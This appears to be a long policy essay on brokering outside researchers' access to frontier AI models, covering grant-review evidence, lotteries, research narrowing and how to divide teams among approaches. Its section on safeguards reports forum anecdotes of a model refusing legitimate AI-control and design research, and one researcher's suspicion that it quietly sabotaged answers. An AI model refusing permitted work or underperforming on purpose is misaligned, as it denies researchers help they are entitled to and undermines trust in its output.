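Discussion makes reviewers agree, but it doesn't necessarily make them right. Carnes and Pier (2017) measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Before discussion, agreement between individual reviewers was 0.08. Afterward, agreement within panels rose to 0.67, but agreement between panels was −0.05, so another panel would probably have reached a different consensus.

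This is good evidence for giving refused projects a second review, either by another broker or by a separate panel at the same one. The new reviewers should not sit in on the first panel's discussion.

### What reviewers get right

Despite this disagreement, review scores contain some useful information. Li and Agha (2015), in *Big names or big ideas*, followed more than 130,000 research grants that the NIH awarded between 1980 and 2008. According to slides from COSSA (2015), an American association for the social sciences, a score one standard deviation better was associated with 16% more citations, 20% more high-impact publications and 15% more follow-on patents among applicants with similar records.

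Panels could therefore see something that the applicant's reputation didn't already show. But Li and Agha studied only successful applications, so they could not tell what the rejected ones would have produced, or whether reviewers regularly turned away brilliant but strange proposals. Good scores could also help a project later, for instance by giving the researcher prestige.

Scores also seem less useful for choosing among the best applications. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (2016) reanalysed the 102,740 grants in the top 20 percentiles and found that their scores distinguished poorly between more and less productive projects. This group matters because a funder with little money makes its hardest choices there. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* offers a possible reason. Pairs of reviewers agreed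 about 81% of the time on whether poorer applications deserved funding, but only about a third of the time on the top ones.

A broker could probably trust its merit reviewers to reject confused or trivial projects, but it would have much less reason to trust their choice between two strong studies for the last place.

### Does having one funder make it worse?

The best-known comparison is between the NIH and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private American foundation that gives selected scientists long-term support and tolerates early failures. NIH grants ran for three to five years and had more specific aims. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) examined whether these terms affected what scientists produced.

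The researchers studied 73 scientists whom HHMI began supporting between 1993 and 1995, and followed their work until 2006. According to MIT News, the comparison groups were 393 NIH-funded winners of early-career prizes and 92 scientists with an NIH award for highly promising projects. The researchers gave more weight to NIH-funded scientists whose earlier records resembled those of the HHMI group, and compared how each group's work changed over time.

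Azoulay and colleagues found that HHMI investigators produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate and changed the direction of their research more, as measured partly by new keywords in their papers.

However, HHMI did not choose its investigators at random. Its selectors may have spotted scientists who were about to do their best work, and adjusting for past publications could not fully correct for that. The blog Nintil calls the effect so large that it is perhaps too good to be true, and doubts that the model would work beyond a narrow elite. HHMI's support also combined tolerance of failure with prestige and a longer contract, so the study cannot separate their effects.

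Even if the effect is real, it concerns how a funder treats scientists, and the NIH could adopt HHMI's terms for some of its own grants without changing the number of funders. The case for a second funder is that somebody had to try those terms first, and HHMI could do so without persuading the NIH that they would work. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, in *NIH Peer Review*, describe the NIH as the largest single funder of life-science research, spending about $30 billion a year.

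*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), by Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin, compared fields in the life sciences that lost a star scientist to an early death with similar fields whose stars lived. After a death, the star's collaborators published less in the field and outsiders published more. The outsiders' papers were disproportionately likely to be highly cited. Azoulay and his colleagues suggest that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a leader who was still active.

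An early death is closer to a random event than HHMI's choice of scientists, but the comparison still depends on having found similar fields. It is not direct evidence about funders, but it suggests that researchers may avoid a subject before anyone formally refuses them. A single access broker that relied on one eminent adviser could discourage applications in the same way, and its approval rate would not reveal the problem.

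*Concentration or Dispersal of Research Funding?* (2020), a review of 92 papers by Kaare Aagaard, Alexander Kladakis and Mathias Nielsen, found that most of the arguments favoured spreading money more widely, and that many of the empirical studies showed constant or diminishing returns as grants grew. These studies have a selection problem too, because successful scientists tend to win the large grants. The money may therefore not be the cause of any increase in their output, and those whose output doesn't increase may already have been near the limit of what one group can do.

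The review is mainly about how many scientists receive money, rather than how many funders there are. One funder could support a thousand small teams, and ten could all support the same famous laboratory. Similarly, a single broker could give many teams brief access, which may be better than giving a few teams all the secure places. The review therefore gives little reason to prefer several brokers over one that spreads access widely.

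None of these studies isolates the effect of having one funder, but a simpler argument for having several is that they give rejected projects another chance. Boudreau and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers abandon between a third and a half of rejected proposals, along with the associated lines of work. Suppose each broker would approve 70% of ordinary sound projects but only 40% of unusual ones of equal merit. By the earlier formula for independent gates, 97% of the ordinary projects and 78% of the unusual ones would win approval from at least one of three brokers. Unusual projects would still be at a disadvantage, but the share rejected everywhere would fall from 60% with one broker to 22% with three, as long as the researchers kept applying.

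### Why an access reviewer may be more cautious still

A grant panel that backs a bad project usually wastes some money. An access reviewer who admits a dangerous team could be responsible for a stolen model or an attack, and the reviewer's name will be on record. If the reviewer refuses a good team, the study never happens, so nobody can point to the danger it would have found. Critics of drug regulators similarly complain that patients harmed by an approved drug can be counted, while those who would have benefited from a rejected one are much harder to identify.

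Suppose admitting one hazardous project would do as much harm as losing 100 sound ones. A project would then be worth admitting if its chance of being hazardous were below about 1 in 100. But a reviewer who feels all the harm from a hazardous admission and only a tenth of the loss from a wrongful refusal will admit a project only if that chance is below about 1 in 1,000. That reviewer will refuse a project with a 1-in-500 chance of being hazardous, even though it is worth admitting.

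A grant panel also differs from an access broker in that it normally has money to give away, so it has to choose somebody. Boudreau and colleagues report that the NIH funded fewer than one in six applications, but it did fund some. An access broker could leave its secure rooms half empty and attribute this to high standards.

This is an argument from incentives, and the grant studies can't confirm it because their reviewers were not guarding anything dangerous. Some caution is also justified. One serious leak could lead developers to shut out every university team, so a single broker would have good reason to be careful. If there were several brokers, each would gain from the teams it admitted but share the damage from a leak with the others, so some might take too little care.

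Competition could, on the other hand, make wrongful refusals visible. If one broker rejects a study that another admits, and the study finds a serious flaw, the first broker looks foolish. A sole broker would never face this embarrassment, and it would learn of its mistakes only by asking the teams it refused what happened to their work, which few organisations would do without being told to.

### Lotteries, reserved places and champions

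A single broker can also change its rules to admit more unusual work, for example by using a partial lottery, in which reviewers remove the weak proposals and a random draw chooses among the rest. *No Agreement Among Reviewers of Grant Applications*, a University of Wisconsin–Madison paper by Pier and her co-authors, recommends such a system for grants.

If 300 safe projects apply for 100 places, and reviewers remove the weakest 100 and draw lots among the others, each remaining project has a 50% chance. This helps an unusual project ranked 150th, which strict ranking would have rejected. But it also halves the chance of the project ranked first, which seems wasteful given Li and Agha's results. The broker could instead admit the top 30 directly and draw lots for the other 70 places among the next 170, giving each of those projects a 41% chance. In either version, the lottery can't help a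 project so strange that reviewers remove it at the start.

Since 2013, New Zealand's Health Research Council has used a lottery to award its Explorer Grants, which support unconventional ideas. In a 2020 survey by Mengyao Liu and colleagues, 63% of the applicants who replied found random selection acceptable for these grants, but only 40% accepted it for other types of grant. This shows that a funder can run a lottery without widespread opposition from applicants, although people who apply to such a scheme may be unusually tolerant of it. The survey does not establish whether the lottery led to better research.

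Lotteries could eventually provide better evidence on that question than most of the studies above. Winners and losers of a random draw should be similar on average, so later differences between them would show what access achieved. A broker would need to keep in touch with both groups and run enough draws to distinguish the effect of access from chance.

Reserved places are simpler. The broker could set aside ten of its 100 places for unusual projects and require reviewers to fill them. It would have to define "unusual". Boudreau and colleagues suggest giving reviewers a statistical measure of novelty, such as the keyword pairs they used. But applicants would soon learn to add odd keywords, so a panel would still have to decide whether a combination was original or merely peculiar. The NIH has run a separate competition for unusually bold research, the Pioneer Award, since 2004, so even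 a dominant funder can do this.

A champion rule lets one enthusiastic reviewer get a project funded even if the others dislike it. Denmark's Villum Foundation has given reviewers this power in its Villum Experiment programme. *Choose Your Moments* (Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader, 2023) points out that the usual practice of averaging scores works against novel ideas, because they are less likely to get consistently high ratings. A project that scores 10, 7 and 4 has the same average as one that scores three sevens, although only the first has a champion.

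How much the rule helps depends on whether unusual projects divide reviewers or get lower marks from all of them. Suppose an ordinary project averages 6 out of 10 and an equally good unusual one averages 5. Each has three reviewers, whose scores follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 1.7 for ordinary projects. Both rules below would admit half of the ordinary projects.

| Spread of scores for the unusual project | Admitted by average score | Admitted by its highest score |
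| --- | --- | --- |
| Same as for ordinary projects (1.7) | 15% | 22% |
| Much wider (3.0) | 28% | 51% |

In the second case, a champion rule removes the disadvantage completely. But Boudreau and colleagues found no sign that reviewers disagreed more about the most novel proposals, so the smaller gain may be more realistic. Champion rules and lotteries belong only in the merit review. In the hazard check, a champion rule would bring back the unilateralist's curse.

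With these rules, a single broker could correct for much of its reviewers' caution, perhaps at a lower cost than adding a second broker. But the broker's director would have to adopt the rules, and would face pressure to drop them after the first admitted project that caused embarrassment. Funders could make the rules harder to drop by writing a minimum number of lottery or reserved places into the broker's contract. With several brokers, unusual projects could still apply elsewhere if one broker gave up its lottery, unless the developers' anger had frightened the other brokers too.

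## How access and resources narrow AI research

Researchers drop some unusual projects before any reviewer sees them because they can't get the computing power, data or model they need. If many researchers do this for the same reasons, the field narrows. At the extreme, it becomes a research monoculture, in which most work follows the same few approaches and so shares their errors.

There is reasonable evidence that poor access changes what individual researchers study. It is much less clear how far AI research as a whole has narrowed, or why.

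### Measuring how narrow a field is

One way to measure how narrow research is is to sort papers into topics and see how evenly they divide. The Herfindahl index squares each topic's share of the papers and adds the squares. If ten topics each have 10% of the papers, the index is 0.1. If one has 55% and the other nine have 5% each, it is 0.325. Dividing 1 by the index gives the effective number of topics, which is ten in the first case and about three in the second.

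The Rao-Stirling index also accounts for how different the topics are. It multiplies the shares of each pair of topics by the distance between them, then adds up the results. A field split equally between two topics scores 0.05 if they are 0.2 apart and 0.225 if they are 0.9 apart. Researchers can estimate the distance from how rarely two topics appear in the same paper.

The Gini coefficient, better known from studies of income inequality, is a common measure of how unevenly papers use datasets. It is 0 if papers use every dataset equally and 1 if they all use the same one. Suppose papers on some task use five datasets 50 times in total. If the most popular dataset is used 34 times and the others four times each, the Gini coefficient is 0.6, after a standard correction for small samples.

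A third method is to measure how much papers' methods or vocabulary overlap, but shared vocabulary can be misleading. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) found that papers in the health and life sciences had become more alike, especially after 2022. Much of this increase in similarity disappeared when the researchers removed 105 stock phrases, because the papers had come to share a format more than a subject.

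A topic can also grow while its share of papers falls. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, counted 2,445 papers at five leading AI conferences in 2017 and 19,800 in 2025. A topic whose share fell from 10% to 5% over that time would still have grown from about 245 papers a year to 990.

### Has AI research narrowed?

*A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) measured the diversity of AI papers in a large preprint archive in several ways. On most measures, diversity rose strongly after 2012, as researchers found new uses for deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. Diversity levelled off from about 2017, and in some further tests it fell. The evidence up to 2020 was therefore stronger for stagnation than for decline.

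The researchers also compared random samples of 1,000 papers published after 2015. Papers involving companies were less diverse on every measure. Companies concentrated on subjects such as language, advertising and hardware for deep learning, while academics did relatively more work on health and ethics.

This difference is less certain when comparing individual organisations. In 18 regressions covering 188 organisations, only five estimates of the gap were statistically significant, although all five showed companies doing narrower research. MIT and Stanford were among the narrowest organisations, along with Google and Microsoft, but these rankings were very uncertain.

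In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) studied the datasets used as benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare their systems. Between 2015 and 2020, the Gini coefficient for a typical task rose by about 0.11, after adjusting for the task's size and age. The median coefficient reached 0.60, as in the example with five datasets. Concentration grew more slowly in language research. Across the field, datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all uses.

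Studies that use the same dataset share its faults. In face recognition, the creators or hosts of two of the eight most popular datasets have withdrawn them, one after serious ethical violations. Only about 7% of papers on image generation used datasets made for image generation.

Newer studies show how quickly language models have spread. Khanbayov and Kurban found that fewer than 340 papers a year (under 4%) had "language model" among their keywords up to 2022, compared with 3,720 (about 19%) in 2025. The term now appears often even at a computer-vision conference that had no papers on large language models before 2020. But papers that share this keyword may address completely different questions, and four-fifths of papers in 2025 did not have it.

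*How Does Research Evolve?* (2026) compared 2022–2024 with 2019–2021 and found that some older machine-learning topics had shrunk in absolute numbers. Graph learning, which handles data about networks, was among the five that declined most. But Khanbayov and Kurban list graph neural networks among the topics that grew steadily. Differences in the samples or in how the researchers labelled topics may explain the disagreement.

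The studies also differ on when any narrowing began. According to *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026), inequality between topics fell until around 2012 and then rose, possibly because deep learning overshadowed other work. But Klinger and colleagues found that topics became more balanced in the first few years after 2012.

All these studies cover AI research in general. Safety research is a small part of it and could have broadened while the rest narrowed, or the reverse.

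### Why researchers converge

One explanation is what the computer scientist Sara Hooker calls a hardware lottery. Klinger and colleagues summarise her argument as saying that an idea's success depends partly on whether suitable hardware, software and data happen to exist. Many of the main ideas behind deep learning date from the 1950s and 1980s, but researchers could not use them at scale until the 2010s. Graphics processors, chips that engineers had developed for video games, were important in making this possible. Once deep learning worked, it attracted investment, which paid for more data and computers and made deep learning still more attractive.

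Researchers might have passed over an equally good idea because it needed a different kind of chip. This account fits the history well, but nobody can test it by rerunning the 2010s with different chips.

Computing costs also limit who can take part. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that participation in elite AI conferences correlates strongly with access to specialised hardware. The correlation does not prove that hardware gets papers accepted, since strong research groups may attract more money to buy it.

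Benchmarks may favour some methods over others. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) describes Koch and Peterson's argument that benchmarks suit deep learning because its scores improve reliably with more data and computing. Scientists who need a record score to publish will find it safer to improve a proven method than to invent a new one. Koch and Peterson think this partly explains why several older methods faded after about 2014, though they may also have faded because deep learning worked better.

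Industry hires many of the people who might otherwise try different approaches. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) cites an estimate that 70% of new AI PhDs go straight to companies. Yet Klinger and colleagues found that companies' share of AI papers had not grown much in the years before 2020, so hiring alone could not explain the stagnation they observed.

They suggest that companies might instead influence what others study. Papers involving companies received about 26 citations on average, compared with 14 for other papers, and still received roughly twice as many after adjusting for topic and year. That could reflect influence, better work or both. Direct collaboration may matter less now, since *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) finds less joint work between universities and companies than expected. The paper does not establish whether their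 research topics are drifting apart.

Dependence on a few funders may also narrow AI research. *Open Science, Closed Models* (Trišović and Sivaloganathan, 2026) linked 104,226 scientific papers to their funding and to the AI models they used. Papers supported by cloud companies' computing credits were less likely to use models with openly published weights. Papers supported by donated hardware or time on large shared computers were more likely to use such models, and to build on a model instead of just running it.

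The form of support may matter as well as the amount. Free credits for one company's models give a team a reason to study those models, but teams that already preferred closed models may have been more likely to seek the credits. Trišović and Sivaloganathan stress that they measured associations, and nearly half of the papers they studied had no identifiable funding. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that papers with money from large technology companies are also more insular, but it too compares papers that may differ in other ways.

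None of these AI studies isolates a cause of narrowing. The better causal evidence that access changes research is that the American economists published more after a center for accessing confidential data opened on their campus.

### How access shapes the choice of project

For *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) interviewed 12 AI researchers about how access to models affected their work. Seven, all based mainly at universities, said that access could determine whether they pursued a project at all. One said that their lab had "settled on other projects to avoid the limitations". Another wanted to study how fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour, but couldn't without a practical way to fine-tune one. The largest open models were too expensive and complicated to use instead.

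Smaller open models often lacked the ability a researcher wanted to study. One interviewee was interested in how a model keeps track of words after a user replaces them with names such as *x* and *y*. GPT-4 could do this easily, but open models at the time struggled, and it makes little sense to look for the mechanism behind an ability a model barely has.

Bucknall and Trager also examined 66 AI safety papers. Of the 37 by company researchers, 26 relied on models that their own organisation had built, compared with one of the 18 by academics. None of the 25 interpretability papers relied only on a developer's programming interface, but five of the 15 papers on evaluation did. One would expect this if the interfaces let outsiders test a model's behaviour but not look inside it.

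Safety research in the sample looked fairly balanced across the four broad areas that Bucknall and Trager defined, with an effective number of about 3.5 areas, but each area could still contain a lot of similar work. The sample started with papers from five AI companies and safety organisations and added papers that cited them, so it probably under-represents research with little connection to those groups.

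Twelve interviews are too few to show how common abandoned projects are. Researchers may also blame access for projects they would have dropped anyway, and open models have improved greatly since 2023. But these researchers described directly why they abandoned projects, which can't be learned from counts of published papers because abandoned projects don't produce any.

Harrington and Vermeulen (2024) reviewed six developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, in *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, a report supported by the Mozilla Foundation. They concluded that developers can use their control over access to favour research that matches their own priorities or threatens their business less. Developers that invited outsiders to test unreleased models mainly had them test for risks the developers already considered important.

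Researchers who probed released models could lose their accounts, and few developers had an adequate appeals process. Harrington and Vermeulen did not measure how often developers turned away research for commercial reasons, so they provide stronger evidence that bias could occur than that it did.

They also say that no single outside organisation, such as a government AI safety institute, should be responsible for all external research, because this would limit expertise and create bottlenecks. Yet they recommend an independently mediated access programme, which sounds much like a broker. The two positions are compatible if the mediator admits many kinds of researchers and leaves the research to them.

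### When safeguards block safety research

In mid-2026, some researchers commenting on a forum post, *Model access for third-parties*, said that safeguards on AI models had also hindered their work. One said that safeguards against cyberattacks had been a "huge issue" for their work on AI control, which aims to prevent harm even from models that try to cause it. Another, a strategy researcher at the think tank Forethought, reported being blocked "reasonably often" during about five days of using Anthropic's Claude Fable.

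A third asked Fable for help with unusual model designs and got refusals. They worried it might also be quietly sabotaging the answers it did give, so they stopped using it for this work.

Other users had better experiences. One had spent about two million tokens on interpretability work with small models without trouble, and agreed that earlier material in a long conversation might have caused the third researcher's refusals. The post's author had not seen outside safety researchers complain about refusals and did not expect safeguards to become a major barrier.

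These anecdotes aren't enough to estimate how often safeguards block legitimate research, because they come from people who chose to comment and because developers can change their filters at any time. If blocks are common, they will discourage research on some subjects more than others, since the filters target topics such as hacking, biology and AI development.

Commenters said that OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol without these restrictions for a pre-release evaluation, whereas Apollo Research had no such access to Fable. A broker could negotiate similar exemptions for less well-known teams and record what the filters blocked.

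### When every broker uses the same rule

Brokers could also narrow the field if they all chose projects the same way. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed that a screening algorithm can be the best choice for each employer and still lead to worse hiring when every employer uses it. This can happen even if the algorithm is more accurate than the employers' own judgement.

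In a small example, two brokers have one place each, and three teams apply. One project is excellent (worth 10), one is ordinary (worth 2), and one is worth nothing. A broker's own reviewers rank the excellent project first 70% of the time, and an AI reviewer does so 85% of the time. Otherwise, both rank it last. The brokers choose in random order, and the second takes its favourite of the remaining two.

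This table gives the average value of the project that a broker gets:

| This broker's method | Other broker uses its own reviewers | Other broker uses the AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Its own reviewers | 5.55 | 5.18 |
| The AI | 6.38 | 5.25 |

Each broker does better with the AI whatever the other does, so both adopt it. Each then averages 5.25, but would have averaged 5.55 if both had kept their own reviewers. At least one of two independent sets of reviewers will recognise the excellent project 91% of the time. Two brokers using the same AI will either both recognise it or both miss it, so it gets in only 85% of the time.

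This result depends on how accurate the AI is. An AI that recognised the excellent project 95% of the time would beat two independent sets of reviewers even if both brokers used it. But with either AI, the field does best when only one broker uses it. In the original example, the excellent project then gets in 95.5% of the time, assuming the AI and the human reviewers make mistakes independently.

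This could happen even if brokers never agreed on a common method. They might buy reviewing software from the same company, as the 156 employers in the pymetrics study did, or build their own on the same frontier model. Human reviewers would have a similar problem if every broker gave points for the same things, such as strong benchmark results. A single broker with one scoring rule already has this weakness.

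Sharing a rule makes more sense for the hazard check, but an applicant who learned to fool a shared AI could then fool it at every broker.

As a safeguard, each broker could admit a few projects that its own reviewers liked but the AI ranked low. If those projects did well, the broker would have evidence that the AI was overlooking some good projects.

### When convergence is progress

Researchers also converge because some ideas work better than others. Deep learning solved problems that earlier methods could not, and continuing to divide effort equally among approaches would have meant ignoring those results. Klinger and colleagues acknowledge that some diversity may be dysfunctional, for example if academics keep using old techniques because they lack the skills or equipment for new ones.

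Shared benchmarks also have advantages. Koch and colleagues point out that a rich institution can pay for a dataset once and let poorer ones use it, and that a common measure makes it easier to see whether a field is improving. Some concentration is also necessary to find out whether a benchmark is any good. If ten teams each tested a different model for deception, each with its own test, nobody could tell which model was most deceptive.

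The reason researchers gave up an approach therefore matters. If the approach kept failing fair tests, its decline is probably progress. If they left because no developer would let them read activations, the decline is not evidence about whether the approach works. The academics who told Bucknall and Trager that they had changed projects for lack of access are examples of the second case. A broker could learn how many others did the same by asking every applicant what they would have studied if access had been no obstacle, though it would also need to ask researchers who never applied.

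## The case for backing several research approaches at once

Nobody knows how well the approaches that researchers gave up for lack of access would have worked. In alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims that people intend, this uncertainty leads to an argument for having several access brokers:

- Nobody knows which approach to alignment will work.
- Each extra team on the same approach adds less than the one before.
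- Brokers with different judgements admit different approaches.
- Several brokers therefore raise the chance that some approach succeeds.

The argument for backing several research approaches is fairly strong. It is a much weaker argument for having several brokers, because one broker could deliberately back several approaches, and several brokers could all choose the same one.

### What outside researchers are trying

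The forum post *Model access for third-parties* lists many kinds of work that people outside the leading AI companies are doing. Some develop safety techniques for those companies to adopt. Others work on alignment theory or interpretability. A few want to reach a good future without superhuman AI, for example by uploading human brains to computers or making adults more intelligent. Others work on hardware that could verify compliance with an agreement to slow AI development.

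These approaches are very different, and someone who thought alignment was nearly solved would have little reason to work on brain uploading. But this variety doesn't necessarily mean that researchers disagree, because two teams could agree on the odds of every approach and divide the work between them. A survey asking researchers how likely each approach is to succeed would be better evidence of disagreement.

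The post also leaves open whether giving three to five organisations better access would capture most of the benefit, or whether returns diminish slowly enough to justify access for everyone on the list.

### Parallel research

The economist Richard Nelson studied a similar problem for the US Air Force, which had to decide how many competing designs to pay for. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959), he favoured running several projects at once when the Air Force wanted a large technical advance, did not know which design was best, and could build prototypes cheaply compared with the whole system. He developed the analysis in a 1961 journal article.

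Parallel work is most useful when the early stages reveal a lot. In a hypothetical example, the first phase of any design costs $10 million and shows whether finishing it will cost $60 million or $140 million, which are equally likely. A single design costs $110 million on average. If the Air Force starts two and finishes only the cheaper one, it spends $20 million on first phases and an average of $80 million on finishing, or $100 million. Starting three and finishing the cheapest also costs $100 million on average, and starting four costs $105 million.

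The advantage disappears when there is less uncertainty. If finishing a design cost either $90 million or $110 million, one design would still average $110 million, but two would average $115 million.

For AI research, the cheap first phase might be query access. In the earlier cost examples, a query project cost $52,000 with one broker, while a place in a lightly used secure facility cost $1.05 million. A broker could therefore try ten approaches through queries for about half the price of one secure place, then move the most promising into the facility. Interpretability research needs a model's internals from the start, so this would suit it only if the team could begin with an open model.

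Approaches can also fail completely, a possibility that *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) considers. If success is worth $100 million and each independent attempt costs $5 million, the best number of attempts to run at once is four when each has a 50% chance of success and seven when each has a 20% chance. Lower odds can therefore justify trying more approaches, although below 5% even one attempt would not be worth its cost. Trying them one at a time would be cheaper, because the funder could stop at the first success, but it could take too long if AI is advancing quickly.

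### Dividing 100 teams

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, the philosopher Philip Kitcher (1990) asks how a scientific community should divide its members between rival methods. He imagines chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule. X-ray photographs offer each chemist better odds than building models by guesswork, so they all use X-rays. But only model-building would have worked, and they never find the structure.

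In one version of Kitcher's model, a method succeeds with probability *p*(1 − *e*^(−*kn*)) when *n* people work on it. The chance that it would succeed with unlimited effort is *p*, and *k* measures how quickly the probability of success approaches *p* as more people join. Kitcher assumes that at most one method can succeed.

In a hypothetical example, a broker has places for 100 teams. Approach A is right with probability 0.6 and approach B with probability 0.4. If *n* teams work on the right approach, they succeed with probability 1 − *e*^(−0.03*n*).

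| Teams on A | Teams on B | Chance of success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0 | 57% |
| 90 | 10 | 66% |
| 80 | 20 | 73% |
| 57 | 43 | 78% |
| 50 | 50 | 78% |

The hundredth team on approach A raises the chance of success by 0.09 percentage points, because 99 others are already working on it. The first team on approach B raises it by about 1.2 points, 13 times as much, even though B is less likely to be right. Moving ten teams to B brings almost half of the possible gain. An even split is nearly as good as the best split, so the broker doesn't need to know the odds precisely.

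Kitcher's formula for the best number of teams on A is (*kN* + ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂)/2*k*, where *N* is the total number of teams and *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the chances that A and B are right. In the example, this is (3 + 0.405)/0.06, or about 57. With 100 teams, at least one should work on B if B's chance of being right is above about 5%. With 13 teams or fewer and the original odds, all of them should work on A.

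Much of the gain depends on assuming that B must be right if A is wrong. If A and B worked or failed independently, with the same probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the 57–43 split would succeed about 64% of the time. That is only seven points better than putting every team on A, compared with 21 points in the original example. Alignment approaches may well overlap in this way, since a better understanding of a model's internals could also improve methods for monitoring it.

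Researchers might divide themselves among approaches without a broker's help. Kitcher supposes that scientists want a prize and that everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of winning it, so a method becomes less attractive as more people use it. In the example, teams that thought this way would settle at 68 on A and 32 on B, with a 77% chance of success. A broker that admitted only the approach it considered most promising would prevent this division and leave the field worse off than if the teams had chosen for themselves.

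Scientists who persist with an unpopular theory can help their field. In the 1920s and 1930s, calculations seemed to show that no force could move the continents, but a few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory of continental drift, which turned out to be right. Kitcher also mentions the chemist Joseph Priestley, who persisted with the mistaken phlogiston theory of burning. He thinks the community benefited from giving that theory every chance too, but people who use history to defend unpopular research can easily forget the cases where the theory was wrong.

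### Should researchers hear less from one another?

A field can begin with several approaches and abandon the right one too soon. *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* (Wu and O'Connor, 2022) describes how scientists once debated whether acid or bacteria caused stomach ulcers. An influential 1954 study convinced them that bacteria could not live in the stomach, so they settled on acid. The study was flawed, but scientists accepted its conclusion until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall's work in the 1980s.

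The philosopher Kevin Zollman used this case to illustrate a model in which well-informed researchers make such mistakes more often. In the simpler version of the model, from 2007, an old treatment works 50% of the time and a new one works 50.1% of the time, but the researchers think the new one's rate could instead be 49.9%. In each round, every researcher tries her preferred treatment 1,000 times, then updates her beliefs using her own results and those of the colleagues she hears from.

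Researchers who prefer the old treatment learn nothing about the new one. If everyone sees the same unlucky results, they may all abandon the new treatment, and nobody will collect the data that could correct the mistake. If the researchers hear only from their two neighbours in a ring, those results spread more slowly and somebody is more likely to keep testing. Zollman found that the ring reached the right answer more often than a fully connected group, but took longer.

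*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran the model with a much wider range of parameter values. With ten researchers, the ring's advantage fell below two percentage points when the new treatment worked 51% of the time, and vanished at 52.5%. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the fully connected group was right 99.12% of the time and the ring 100%, but the connected group needed 20 rounds on average, compared with 1,977 for the ring.

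In models of research communities, hearing less from one another helps researchers only when the problem is hard, either because there are few researchers, because each round produces little data, or because the theories barely differ. Some alignment research may fit this description, since small teams often study a few AI models and get ambiguous results. However, Rosenstock and colleagues warn that these community models are too simple to show which real communities would benefit.

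Experiments have produced conflicting results. Wu and O'Connor cite one in which groups of six solved problems by building on earlier discoveries. Less connected groups found the most advanced solutions much more often than groups in which everyone saw every member's work. In another experiment, poor connections were generally a disadvantage. In a later review, Zollman (2025, in *Beliefs and Social Networks*) concludes that the connections in a group have no simple relationship to the reliability of its beliefs.

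This is a poor reason for brokers to hide results from one another. Rosenstock and colleagues suggest better ways to avoid settling too early, such as having some researchers keep testing the less promising theory and requiring more data before the field accepts or rejects a theory. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many apparently different methods help groups in the same way, by keeping several solutions under consideration until the group reaches a consensus.

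Keeping teams apart temporarily can still be useful. Four teams on the Event Horizon Telescope project each produced an image of the same black hole before comparing results, so that none could copy another's mistake. A broker could similarly ask two teams to test a model for deception without seeing each other's work until both had finished.

Developers may already benefit from withholding their results. Wu and O'Connor describe a model in which a small group of company researchers reads everyone else's results but keeps its own secret, and so becomes more likely to reach the truth. The other researchers have less evidence, so they spend longer exploring poor options, and the company learns from what they find. A broker that won the right to publish more results could make this exchange fairer.

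### Would several brokers choose different approaches?

Kitcher imagines a "philosopher-monarch" who directs all research and wants the community to find the truth. A single broker could do this on a modest scale by reserving 43 of its 100 places for approach B. Wu and O'Connor think central funders are well placed to spread research deliberately because they can see what the whole field is doing. Coordination is harder when the money comes from many sources, although one funder can still choose a different topic after another has committed to one.

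The 100-team example can show how much using different brokers adds by chance. Suppose each broker gives all its places to its favourite approach. Each has a 70% chance of favouring A and a 30% chance of favouring B, regardless of which approach is right. The brokers share the 100 places equally.

| Who fills the places | Average chance of success |
| --- | --- |
| One broker backing its favourite | 51% |
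| Two brokers with independent favourites | 64% |
| Four brokers with independent favourites | 70% |
| Four brokers that always agree | 51% |
| One broker choosing the 57–43 split | 78% |

A single broker that spreads its places across approaches does better than several independent brokers, which in turn do much better than a single broker that gives every place to its favourite approach. A broker that spreads its places doesn't need very good judgement. If it wrongly gave A a 90% chance of being right, it would choose an 87–13 split, which would succeed about 69% of the time.

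Brokers may also find it hard to stay independent of one another. If their staff trained in the same places and their money came from the same funders, they might all choose A. They could also copy one another for sensible reasons. Zollman gives the example of people who each draw three marbles from a bag and announce in turn whether they think it holds more red or blue. If the fourth person draws two blue marbles and one red, but has heard three people say "red", her best guess is red. Everyone after her reasons similarly, so the group can settle on the wrong colour even when most of the marbles drawn were the right colour. Laboratory experiments largely confirm this prediction.

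A new broker might likewise back A because three established ones had done so, even if its own reviewers slightly preferred B. Later brokers' choices would then add little information. As with merit reviews, it would help if brokers decided before seeing one another's choices.

The case for having different brokers is stronger when the options are not known in advance. The philosopher-monarch in the example lists A and B, but the best approach might be C, which the single broker has never considered or thinks too silly to include. Wu and O'Connor acknowledge that models like Zollman's leave out the invention of new theories, and suggest that people from different backgrounds may consider a wider range of hypotheses. A broker with unusual staff might therefore find C, which four brokers with similar staff would probably all miss.

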